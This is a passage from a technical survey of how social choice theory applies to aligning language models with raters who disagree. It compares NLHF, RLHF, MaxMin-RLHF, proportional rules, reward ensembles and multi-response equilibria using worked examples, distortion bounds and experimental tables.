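|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
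| Nash | 0.51 | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.266 |
| Maximin | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The utilitarian policy always produces the minority's preferred response, which leaves the majority with nothing. Maximin does almost the opposite. The 51 percent majority gets a utility of at most 0.1, so the policy has to produce response a 91 percent of the time to make the two groups equally well off. A minority can therefore lose influence under maximin because its preference is strong.

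Strength of feeling doesn't affect the Nash welfare result in this example. Multiplying one group's utilities by ten adds a constant to their logarithms, so the best value of p stays the same. Each response gets a probability equal to the share of raters who prefer it, as under random dictatorship.

The utilitarian and maximin results depend on how the two groups' utilities compare. If both groups valued their preferred response at 1, the utilitarian policy would always produce a, and maximin would produce each response half the time. Maximin would still produce each response half the time if the minority were only 1 percent of raters, because it does not depend on group size.

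*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that includes all three objectives. It averages u^ρ/ρ across people, or log u when ρ is zero. Setting ρ to 1 gives utilitarian welfare, 0 gives Nash welfare, and large negative values approach maximin. With ρ = −1, the policy in the example would produce response *a* 76 percent of the time.

### When noisy choices reveal strength of feeling

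The vote of 51 to 49 assumed that raters always pick the response they prefer. If they sometimes pick the other one, and do so more often when they care less, the votes contain some information about intensity. The usual model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each rater's own utilities:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

Here β is the inverse temperature, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. The share of votes for a in the example depends on it:

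| β | Votes for a from the 51% | Votes for a from the 49% | All votes for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | under 0.1% | 45% |
| 50 | 99.3% | under 0.1% | 50.7% |

At β = 5, the 51 percent choose a only somewhat more often than b, so many of their votes cancel out. The 49 percent almost always choose b, so b wins easily. NLHF without a KL penalty then always produces b, as the utilitarian objective would. Response a wins only when β is above about 39.

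This protection for an intense minority depends on everyone having the same β. Suppose the 51 percent answer very carefully, with β = 50, while the 49 percent are less familiar with the task and have β = 5. Response a then gets 51 percent of the votes and wins. The formula gives the same result whether a group cares less or makes more mistakes.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz and colleagues use this model of noisy choice to compare training methods by their distortion. Distortion is the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves, taken for the worst possible population of raters, with utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that a method may achieve only a quarter of the best average.

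If raters always picked their preferred response, NLHF would have no finite guarantee. Lowering the majority's utility for a from 0.1 to 0.001 would leave the vote at 51 to 49 but make b's average utility 961 times that of a. Noisy choices prevent this because raters who are nearly indifferent between the two responses split almost evenly.

The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let L be ¼, the slope of the curve at zero, and let ℓ be (σ(β) − ½)/β, where σ is the logistic function. For any rater and any two responses x and y,

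P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y))

The steps are as follows.

- If the rater values x at least as much as y, the logistic curve lies on or below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most βL(u(x) − u(y)). Since ℓ is smaller than L, putting ℓ in front of u(y) can only raise the limit.
- If the rater values x less than y, the curve lies on or below a straight line with slope ℓ, so the left side is at most βℓ(u(x) − u(y)). Putting L in front of u(x) can only raise this limit too.
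- The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over raters turns each utility into an average utility.
- An NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Taking x from the NLHF policy and y from that best policy makes the left side at least zero on average, so L times NLHF's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average.

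NLHF's distortion is therefore at most

L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which Gölz and colleagues write as (½ + o(1))β, meaning that it approaches half of β as β grows. If a rater picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

At β = 5, the limit is 2.53. Always producing a in the example would lose a factor of 9.6, so the theorem rules it out, and a does lose the vote. At β = 50, the limit is 25, so NLHF can choose a without breaking the guarantee.

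No method can guarantee less distortion if each rater supplies a single comparison and there are many responses. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every pairwise vote is tied. At β = 5, about 20 percent of raters could value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80 percent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the votes are the same for all of them.

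In this construction, no method can reliably recover the utility of a small group with a strong preference. More comparisons per rater might identify the special response. But if the votes go slightly against that response, it loses to every other one, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to any method that gives such a loser at most an equal share of the probability, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

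Metric distortion, a different model of utility, limits the loss even when raters always vote for their favourite. It treats raters and options as points in a space and measures how badly an option serves a rater by the distance between them. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, note that a maximal lottery's expected total distance is at most three times the lowest possible. They prove that for any option the lottery might select, the total distance is at most about 8.12 times the minimum. In this model, someone who barely prefers a to b is almost equally far from both, so choosing b cannot bring the total distance close to zero. That rules out cases like the one with a ratio of 961, but also many patterns of taste that real raters could have.

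### Why RLHF's guarantee is weaker

Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF can lose more average utility than NLHF in every setting they study:

| Setting | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | about β/2 for large β | at least about β, at most of order β² |
| KL limit, responses drawn independently for each comparison | about β/2 for large β | can grow exponentially with β |
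| KL limit, responses drawn in correlated pairs | about β/2 for large β | no limit |

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is moderately higher than NLHF's. At β = 4.6, the formulas give a distortion between 3.1 and 5.5 for RLHF and 2.34 for NLHF.

The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare responses with one that the trained model can hardly ever produce. Suppose there are three responses, β is 5, and almost all comparisons involve c:

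| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response c loses to a 3.2 percent of the time. It loses to b slightly more often, 3.6 percent of the time, because of the 3 percent who love b, so the reward model scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit keeps c rare, and RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b. The average utility of b is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for a.

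In this example, RLHF favours a tiny minority and leaves almost everyone else worse off. At β = 10, a group of 0.02 percent could have the same effect, and the loss would be about 500-fold. NLHF avoids this because it compares policies within the KL limit against each other, and a beats b by about 71 to 29.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) suggests that Borda would probably do better if the compared responses resembled those the reference policy produces. Developers often take the compared responses from an earlier version of the model, so the worst case may be unusual. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with a cap on rewards and call it "a decent utilitarian aligner". They focus on the mismatch between the training comparisons and the model's own output that drives the exponential example.

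NLHF's guarantee also holds with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but the benchmark is then the best policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as NLHF's policy is. If a group's preferred response is very rare in the reference policy, the benchmark may hardly ever produce it either.

### A good average can leave a group with nothing

Suppose 90 percent of raters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the other 10 percent have the reverse utilities. Always producing a gives the highest possible average utility, 0.9, so a method that does this has no distortion on this population. The 10 percent get zero utility. If the same raters are in this minority on every prompt, they get zero utility on all of them, and the distortion guarantee still holds.

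The same can happen to a majority. In the example with a 51–49 percent split, a noisy vote at β = 5 selects b, which raises the average but leaves the 51 percent with zero.

Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving people who disagree. They leave open how to measure fairness, a question *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) takes up by measuring distortion for each group.

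### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made one of the first attempts to train a language model for its worst-off group. They argued that a single reward model averages over groups, so it represents small, distinctive groups poorly. They proved that, under their assumptions, a lower bound on a group's resulting loss rises as its share of the data falls.

Their method learns a separate reward model for each group. If developers don't know who belongs to which group, they choose a number of groups and use a form of expectation–maximization, an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

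- assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable;
- refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

Policy training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward, with a KL penalty. In symbols, if r_g is the reward for group g, the objective is

max over π, min over g, of the average of r_g(y) for responses y drawn from π, minus τ KL(π, π_ref)

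*MPO* (2025) points out that the maximin objective generalizes methods that maximize a fixed weighted average of several rewards, because it minimizes over the weights instead of fixing them. Like NLHF, it can be seen as a game, but here the opponent chooses which group judges the responses.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 percent preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. Compromise was easy here because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted. If one group had wanted long reviews and the other short ones, no single review could have satisfied both.

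A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

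Most of the minority's loss has already occurred when the other group is twice as large, and increasing the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 adds much less. The outcome is closer to a majority vote than to proportional influence.

They then trained policies and measured how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model:

| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
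|---|---|---|---|
| First, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Group B is the minority in the 10:1 column. Training on a single reward left it worse off than the original model did on all three datasets, while MaxMin-RLHF improved results for both groups. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the group rewards from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. In that column, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is mostly two or three percentage points. With 50 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

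*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly uses controlled data to trace poor results for minorities to averaging during reward learning. It leaves tests on production data and deployed systems to later work.

Group rewards are also hard to compare. A Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between a group's scores. Adding 10 to every score for one group leaves the model's predictions for that group unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. Someone has to choose a common zero point and scale, and this choice can determine which group the policy favours.

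Training on the lowest reward may not produce the best result for the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) tested several ways of combining group rewards on opinion questions that divide eight countries. Training with adaptive weights consistently gave the lowest-scoring country a better result than training on the minimum reward did. Equal results can also mean that every group does less well. Training on the minimum reward often made scores at least as equal across countries as plain averaging did, but the average score was lower than with adaptive weights.

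### What one or two comparisons per rater can reveal

MaxMin-RLHF needs several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them. Many preference datasets lack such records, which limits the welfare objectives anyone can pursue with them.

Even the utilitarian objective cannot always be determined from raters' votes. If 51 percent of raters prefer a and all raters vote for their favourite, the votes are the same whether the minority has the strong preference, as in the example, or the majority does. Response b is better on average in the first case and a in the second. Noisy choices only partly solve this problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough, in general, to learn the average reward, and Halpern and colleagues explain that this holds for any non-linear relation between utility differences and choice probabilities.

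Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) obtain a more hopeful result in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* by adding assumptions. A response's utility is again a weighted sum of its numerical features, but each rater now has separate weights. The overall magnitude of the weights is assumed to be the same for every rater, so no rater cares more than another about every feature. Developers are also assumed to be able to find a prompt and two responses that differ in any combination of features they want to ask about.

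One comparison per rater is then enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Developers can infer the intensity of preferences by asking different raters about many slightly different pairs, because a small change in another feature will reverse a weak preference for a over b but not a strong one. If developers choose the direction of each comparison at random and average the directions that raters favour, the result points towards the average rater's weights.

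But the average doesn't show how widely utilities are spread, which is what egalitarian objectives need to know. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half the raters like formal answers and half like informal ones, and nobody cares about politics.
- In the second, half the raters like left-leaning answers and half like right-leaning ones, and nobody cares about formality.

Any comparison that involves both features splits each population evenly. A developer who wants to avoid great inequality should choose a moderate level of formality for the first population and a politically balanced answer for the second. With one comparison per rater, the developer cannot tell the two populations apart.

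Giving each rater two comparisons reveals the difference between the populations. The first comparison could be between a formal left-leaning answer and an informal right-leaning one, and the second between a formal right-leaning answer and an informal left-leaning one. In the first population, a rater who picks the formal answer in one comparison will also pick it in the other. In the second population, a rater who picks the formal answer in the first comparison because it is left-leaning will pick the informal one in the second. Each comparison splits both populations evenly, so the populations can be distinguished only by linking each rater's two answers.

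Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater determine the whole distribution of weights, not only its spread. A developer could, in principle, optimize any welfare function of utilities in the model, including Nash welfare or an average with a deduction for inequality. One comparison per rater is also enough if it asks whether the preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". This requires developers to control both the size and direction of the difference between the two responses.

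These results describe what one could learn from the data with enough raters. Estimating the full distribution from two comparisons takes more raters than estimating the average, and real preferences may not be weighted sums of known features. Standard NLHF would gain nothing from the extra comparison because it uses only the pooled preference probabilities.

Other kinds of feedback may also help. Halpern and colleagues mention asking raters to choose the best of three responses and recording how long they take to decide. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes similar arguments for richer feedback when groups have systematically different preferences.

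Ding and colleagues use a welfare objective to choose whose feedback to collect, since collecting more from everyone is expensive. An AI model predicts each person's preferences from a profile, and a limited budget is available for real answers to some of the comparisons. A person's utility is the accuracy of the labels that represent them. The method repeatedly buys the answer that would raise estimated welfare the most. When ρ is negative, more of the budget goes to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly.

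They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group with poor labels even when the budget could meet every group's requirements. In experiments on synthetic preferences, they set ρ to −5 and gave double weight to a chosen tenth of the population. With true labels for 20 percent of comparisons, the trained policies closed 75 to 86 percent of the average gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and on true labels alone. More accurate labels could correct errors that make a group look smaller or less consistent than it is, but they would not protect a minority that the majority outvotes under NLHF.

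## Rules that give each group a share of the probability

A developer may want each response to appear in rough proportion to the number of raters who prefer it, regardless of how strongly they feel. Random dictatorship does this by returning the favourite response of a randomly drawn rater, but pooled comparisons are not enough to compute it. Several proposals approximate it or give minorities another kind of share.

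### Two requirements about group size

Kim and colleagues treat all raters with the same favourite response as a group. They propose two requirements, or axioms, for a training method.

Under population-proportional alignment, the probability of each response must be at least α times the share of raters who rank it first, where α is a positive number that may depend on the population. If α is 1, the probabilities match the shares exactly. If α is 0.5, every group's favourite gets at least half of its proportional share.

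Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the group makes up a share w of the raters, the probability of its favourite must not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore give its favourite a probability of 1 only if it includes every rater.

Borda and maximal lotteries violate proportional alignment even when no group is close to a majority. Suppose there are ten responses. Response 1 is the favourite of 11 percent of raters, response 2 of 9 percent, and each of the others of 10 percent. Within each group, raters split evenly on every pair that doesn't include their favourite. Response 1 then beats response 2 by 51 to 49 and every other response by 50.5 to 49.5. It also has the highest Borda score, so both methods always produce it and never produce the favourites of the other 89 percent of raters.

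Both methods also reward misreporting. With three such groups, of about 34.3, 32.3 and 33.3 percent of raters, the maximal lottery gives the first group's favourite all the probability if everyone votes honestly. If everyone in the third group instead claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the votes form a cycle, and the third group's own favourite gets a probability of 0.94. Kim and colleagues describe a group of 45 percent that takes all the probability under Borda by ranking its main rival last.

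Random dictatorship meets both requirements in full, but its result can differ between populations that cast the same pooled votes:

- In one population, three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B.
- In another, two-thirds of raters rank them A, B, C and one-third rank them C, B, A.

In both populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. Random dictatorship would give each response one third of the probability in the first population. In the second, it would give A two-thirds, B nothing and C one third.

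### Estimating how large each group could be

Pooled votes do put a ceiling on the size of each group. Everyone whose favourite is B prefers B to any other response, so these raters cannot outnumber the votes that B gets in its worst contest. The ceiling for a response y is therefore

u(y) = min over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z)

In the example, this is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of B and C. Kim and colleagues then divide the probability in proportion to the ceilings:

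π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), summed over every response z

This gives A one half and the others a quarter each. The split is not exactly proportional for either population. For example, B gets a quarter in the second one, although nobody there ranks it first. But every group in both populations gets at least three-quarters of its share. In general, each group gets at least its share divided by the sum of the ceilings, and that sum is 4/3 here. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes without knowing who the groups are.

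With two responses, the ceilings are the vote shares, so each response's probability equals its share of the vote. A 51 to 49 split produces probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The majority gives up a lot when the vote is close, but less as its share grows. A 90 percent majority would still get its preferred response 90 percent of the time.

The guarantee weakens as the number of responses, M, grows. If every vote is tied, the only safe policy gives each response a probability of 1/M, yet one of them may be the favourite of half the raters and the least favourite of the other half. That response would get only 2/M of its proportional share, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pooled votes can always guarantee more. Their method reaches this limit because any two ceilings add up to at most 1, so M of them add up to at most M/2. The guarantee is typically stronger than this, averaging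 0.34 in simulations with 20 responses, where the worst case is 0.1.

Near-copies are a serious problem for this method. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer any wording of answer A to answer B, and A has nine wordings, which raters choose between at random. Each wording has a ceiling of 0.5, and B has a ceiling of 0.49. The ceilings add up to 4.99, so B's probability is 0.49/4.99, or about 10 percent, even though 49 percent of raters prefer it to A. A language model can reword almost any answer, so the minority's share could depend on how many versions of each answer the developer counts.

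The method favors compromises more than random dictatorship does. In the earlier example of political essays, 40 percent of raters ranked each partisan essay first and 20 percent ranked the balanced one first, but the balanced essay beat each partisan essay by 60 to 40. The ceilings are 0.4 for each partisan essay and 0.6 for the balanced one, so the balanced essay appears 43 percent of the time, more than twice the 20 percent it would get under random dictatorship.

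Groups also gain less by misreporting. A group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, and it cannot raise it above one half if neither its share nor its ceiling exceeds one half.

### Moving back towards the majority's choice

No method can satisfy proportional alignment and also give a Condorcet winner all the probability. At 51 to 49, proportional alignment requires the minority's response to appear sometimes, and the Condorcet condition requires it never to appear. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point in between:

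π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(βu(y))

Here β is a setting the developer chooses, unrelated to the β that described how noisily raters vote. Setting β to zero gives the proportional method. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest ceiling. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because its ceiling is above one half and every other response has a ceiling below one half.

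With two responses, the majority's response gets these probabilities:

| Majority's share | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.56 | 0.885 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | over 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

A setting of 10 still protects a minority of 49 percent but almost eliminates the response of a 10 percent minority. For two responses, the formula is the same as for NLHF with a KL penalty of weight τ = 1/(2β) and a reference policy that matches the raters' split. The important difference from ordinary NLHF is therefore that the reference policy comes from the raters instead of the pretraining text.

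### Films, colours and a small language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from the rankings and measured how often people would prefer the chosen film to a random one. They also divided the probability of each group's favourite film by the group's share of people and recorded the lowest result, which is zero if any group's favourite is never chosen.

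| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The worst-served group got about half its proportional share, but the win rate was 17 percentage points lower than under NLHF. Raising β increased the win rate and reduced the group's share, until the win rate matched RLHF's and the share was zero. The average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the new method at β = 1.

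A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to check every contest. Kim and colleagues therefore train a selector model to find the rival most likely to beat a given response, and estimate the ceilings from those contests. They applied this method to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and compared it with DPO. They left out NLHF because it could not train on their fixed dataset.

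One test used ten colours and 1,000 simulated raters. The other two used answers written by GPT-4.1 for two groups that made up 80 and 20 percent of the population. In the expertise test, one group wanted answers for a schoolchild and the other for a PhD student. In the style test, one wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones.

| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Lowest ratio, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Lowest ratio, DPO |
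|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% | 0.38 |

Here the win rate is against the original model, and β is zero. With two kinds of answer, the theory predicts a ratio of 1, and the trained models fell far short of that. If the smaller group was the underrepresented one, its kind of answer appeared about 3 percent of the time in the expertise test and 10 percent in the style test, instead of 20 percent. The expertise result was hardly better than DPO's. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect of β in these two tests largely to noise from using GPT-4.1 to classify the answers. The KL penalty used in training may also have contributed.

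### Several reward models instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the disagreement in the reward by training a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. A separate policy is then trained for each model. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the models that score a above b equals the share of raters who prefer a. For a 51 to 49 split, one model with weight 0.51 could score a higher and another with weight 0.49 could score b higher.

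Developers can use this approach without knowing who the raters are or sorting them into groups. They do need several raters' opinions on each pair, so a dataset that records only the majority's choice isn't enough.

Calibration on pairs doesn't determine how often each response comes first. If each ranking in the A, B and C example becomes a reward model, the two populations give two ensembles that are both perfectly calibrated to the same votes. If the system picks a model with probability equal to its weight and returns the response that model ranks first, it returns B a third of the time with one ensemble and never with the other. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that developers would have to collect rankings, or choices of the best response from a larger set, to overcome it.

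Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist, but an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. If we draw k raters at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences, the mean squared difference between the share of these raters who prefer a and the population's share is at most 1/(4k). For an average squared error of 0.01, 25 models are enough.

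In practice nobody observes each rater's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first model to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining errors, adjusting the weights after every step. They tested this method on four public datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Ensembles of two to four models predicted vote shares better than any single model that always picks one response could, and the gains leveled off at around six models.

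That benchmark is easy to beat, because a model that predicts only 0 or 1 has a squared error of at least 0.16 on every 60–40 split. The reward models in each ensemble ranked responses differently, as they must to represent different views. But Halpern and colleagues compared those rankings on sampled responses and did not train a policy for each model, so the effect on a finished chatbot is still uncertain.

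How much the majority gives up depends on how developers use the policies. If the system draws one at random by weight, a 51 percent majority gets its preferred response about 51 percent of the time. If users choose the policy that suits them, the majority gives up nothing. The system can also show answers from all the policies or combine them into one statement, but then the majority's answer gets less space or is less clear.

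### Showing the user several responses

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let a model produce k responses to each prompt and the user pick one, so a minority needs only one response that suits it. They compare the k responses with a single response from any rival model, and count a user as satisfied unless that user strictly prefers the rival's response to all k. The largest share of satisfied users that can be guaranteed for every population is k/(k + 1), which is one half for a single response, two-thirds for two and 90 percent for nine.

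Drawing more responses from an NLHF model doesn't achieve this, because at a 51 to 49 split every draw is the majority's response.

Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players. Each player produces a response, and a player scores if a randomly drawn user strictly prefers its response to all the others. (In the multiplayer method of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, a player's payoff is its average result in separate two-way contests, and the NLHF policy is still an equilibrium.) The guarantee follows in three steps:

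- At most one player can score in each round, so if all players use the same policy, each scores with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
- At an equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another policy.
- Any rival's response therefore beats k draws from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

Suppose the split is 51 to 49, k is 2, and p is the probability of a, the majority's response. A player who produces a scores only if both other players produce b and the user prefers a, so the probability of scoring is 0.51(1 − p)². A player who produces b scores with probability 0.49p². These probabilities are equal at equilibrium, so p is 0.505. A user on either side who sees two draws has about a 75 percent chance of seeing the response they prefer.

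A system designed to show one copy of each response would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng instead draw each response independently, because training a model to choose whole sets means searching a far larger space and separate draws can run at the same time.

Small groups can get more than a proportional share of the draws. If a share s of users prefers a, the equilibrium for k draws satisfies

p/(1 − p) = (s/(1 − s))^(1/k)

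For a 90–10 split and two draws, p is 0.75. The majority finds its preferred response in 94 percent of pairs and the minority in 44 percent. With five draws, p falls to 0.61. The majority loses little if people see all five responses, but a product that showed only the first would give a 90 percent majority what it wants 61 percent of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy built for k responses still satisfies at least ℓ/(k + 1) of users when they see only ℓ responses. For a policy built for nine responses and used for one, that guaranteed minimum is 10 percent.

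These shares also depend on how the game treats identical responses. In this game, a player gains nothing by matching another player's response, which encourages variety. If identical responses split the user's vote instead, response a would get a probability of 0.53 with a 51 to 49 split and two draws, and a minority smaller than a third would get nothing. Both versions achieve the two-thirds guarantee, which only requires the policy to include responses that more than a third of users like best.

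The results are mathematical, and training may be difficult. With more than two players, no general theorem guarantees that a model playing against itself will reach the equilibrium, although any point where gradient ascent settles must be an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng also give a two-player version of the problem and prove that self-play on it converges to an optimal policy.

### Lotteries over lotteries

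In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule that uses strength of preference but still decides by majority vote. In his example, three voters each want to be leader. Whoever becomes leader gets a utility of 1, and the other two get 0. A fourth option, anarchy, gives everyone a utility between 0 and one third.

Anarchy beats each candidate by two to one, because the two voters who would lose prefer the small utility they get from anarchy to none. It is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always selects it. Yet all three voters would rather draw the leader at random, which gives each an expected utility of one third. A bland chatbot answer could be the equivalent of anarchy if three groups of raters had incompatible favourites.

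Rankings cannot reveal the problem, because they would be the same if everyone valued anarchy at 0.9.

Garrabrant solves this by treating every lottery over the four options as a candidate. Voters compare lotteries by expected utility, and the rule finds a maximal lottery over this larger set. The result, called a maximal lottery-lottery, is a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries.

The equal draw now beats anarchy by three votes to none. But a coin toss between two of the voters beats the equal draw by two to one. The voter left out can offer one of those two a 60 percent chance of leading and keep 40 percent, which beats the coin toss. Since these lotteries beat each other in cycles, the rule randomizes among them, and by symmetry each voter has a one-third chance of leading.

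One objection is that losing could be much worse than anarchy. Nobody should accept a two-thirds chance of losing if the winner will persecute the losers. The rule can allow for this if the utilities are accurate. If anarchy is worth more than half as much as winning, it beats every lottery, because no lottery can give two voters more than a 50 percent chance of winning each. But developers would need to learn those utilities, and ordinary comparisons of responses do not measure them.

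The rule is also still majoritarian. If 51 percent of raters like a best, choosing a with certainty beats every other lottery by 51 to 49, and the minority gets nothing. The majority gives up its favourite only when no single response has majority support. One possible fix is to allow only lotteries that every rater likes at least as much as random dictatorship. This restores the 51–49 split when there are two responses and allows a compromise that everyone prefers when there are more.

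Garrabrant could not prove that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. Von Neumann's theorem covers a finite set of candidates, but there are infinitely many lotteries, and a tiny change in one can reverse a voter's choice. Standard theorems about infinite games usually require payoffs without such jumps. Allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/n makes the set of lotteries finite. In one example with three candidates, Garrabrant's calculations for n = 30 and n = 40 gave the candidates almost the same chances, about 26, 42 and 32 percent.

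*(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, a later post by the pseudonymous lorxus, offers an existence proof with a different definition. It compares lotteries by the geometric mean of voters' expected utilities instead of by majority vote. That quantity changes smoothly, so a best lottery exists. But maximizing it is the same as maximizing Nash welfare, and a majority's favourite need not win. Garrabrant objected in the comments that this did not prove the original conjecture, and lorxus agreed.

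### When the minority's favourite is false or harmful

A rule that protects an unpopular answer can also protect a false one. Suppose a health question has one accurate answer and one false answer, and 10 percent of raters prefer the false one. For comparison, the table includes the 49 percent minority from before:

| Rule | Chance of a 49% minority's response | Chance of a 10% minority's response |
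|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Proportional method, β = 10 | 0.44 | under 0.001 |
| Calibrated ensemble, one policy drawn by weight | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Equilibrium for two draws, each draw | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Maximal lottery-lottery | 0 | 0 |

If the false answer has a probability of 0.10, about 100,000 of every million users who ask the question would receive it, and most of them would have preferred the accurate one. With two draws, users can reject the false answer, but 44 percent of them would see it. A separate model could choose a response for the user, as Cai and Zheng suggest, but it might give the false answer to people who already believe it.

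The proportional method excludes a response outright only if all raters prefer some other response to it. Raising β removes small minorities' responses, whether or not they are false. If 49 percent of raters supported the false answer, a β of 10 would hardly reduce its probability.

Halpern and colleagues offer a more selective safeguard for ensembles. They remove reward models that disagree with a randomly drawn rater far more often than the best possible model does. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the models that disagree more than 11 times as often as the best possible model have a total weight of at most 10 percent, and removing them keeps the average squared error at or below 0.01.

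But this test measures how often a model disagrees with raters, not whether it is harmful. Suppose two camps disagree on every pair. With a 95–5 split, the minority's model disagrees with a random rater 19 times as often as the majority's, so this threshold removes it. With a 90–10 split the ratio is 9, so the model stays. Neither result depends on whether the minority is right. The score is also an average over all prompts, so a model that is ordinary on most subjects and dangerous on one can pass.

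Maximal lottery-lotteries exclude the false answer here because 90 percent of raters oppose it. But when no answer is the favourite of a majority, the rule could replace a bland but safe answer with a random choice among three harmful ones, if each group of raters liked a different one and ignored the danger to other people.

None of these rules can distinguish a false answer from an unpopular one by votes alone. Developers could remove false or dangerous responses before applying a rule. For some highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest a neutral answer or a refusal, but they warn that an apparently neutral answer can be biased and that refusing too often makes a model less useful.

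## Guarantees for each named rater group

A majority in NLHF is a majority of comparisons, which come from the raters a developer recruits, not from everyone who uses the model. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer response a and complete one comparison each, while the other 40 prefer b and complete two each. Response b then gets 80 votes and a gets 60, so the maximal lottery always produces b, even though most raters prefer a.

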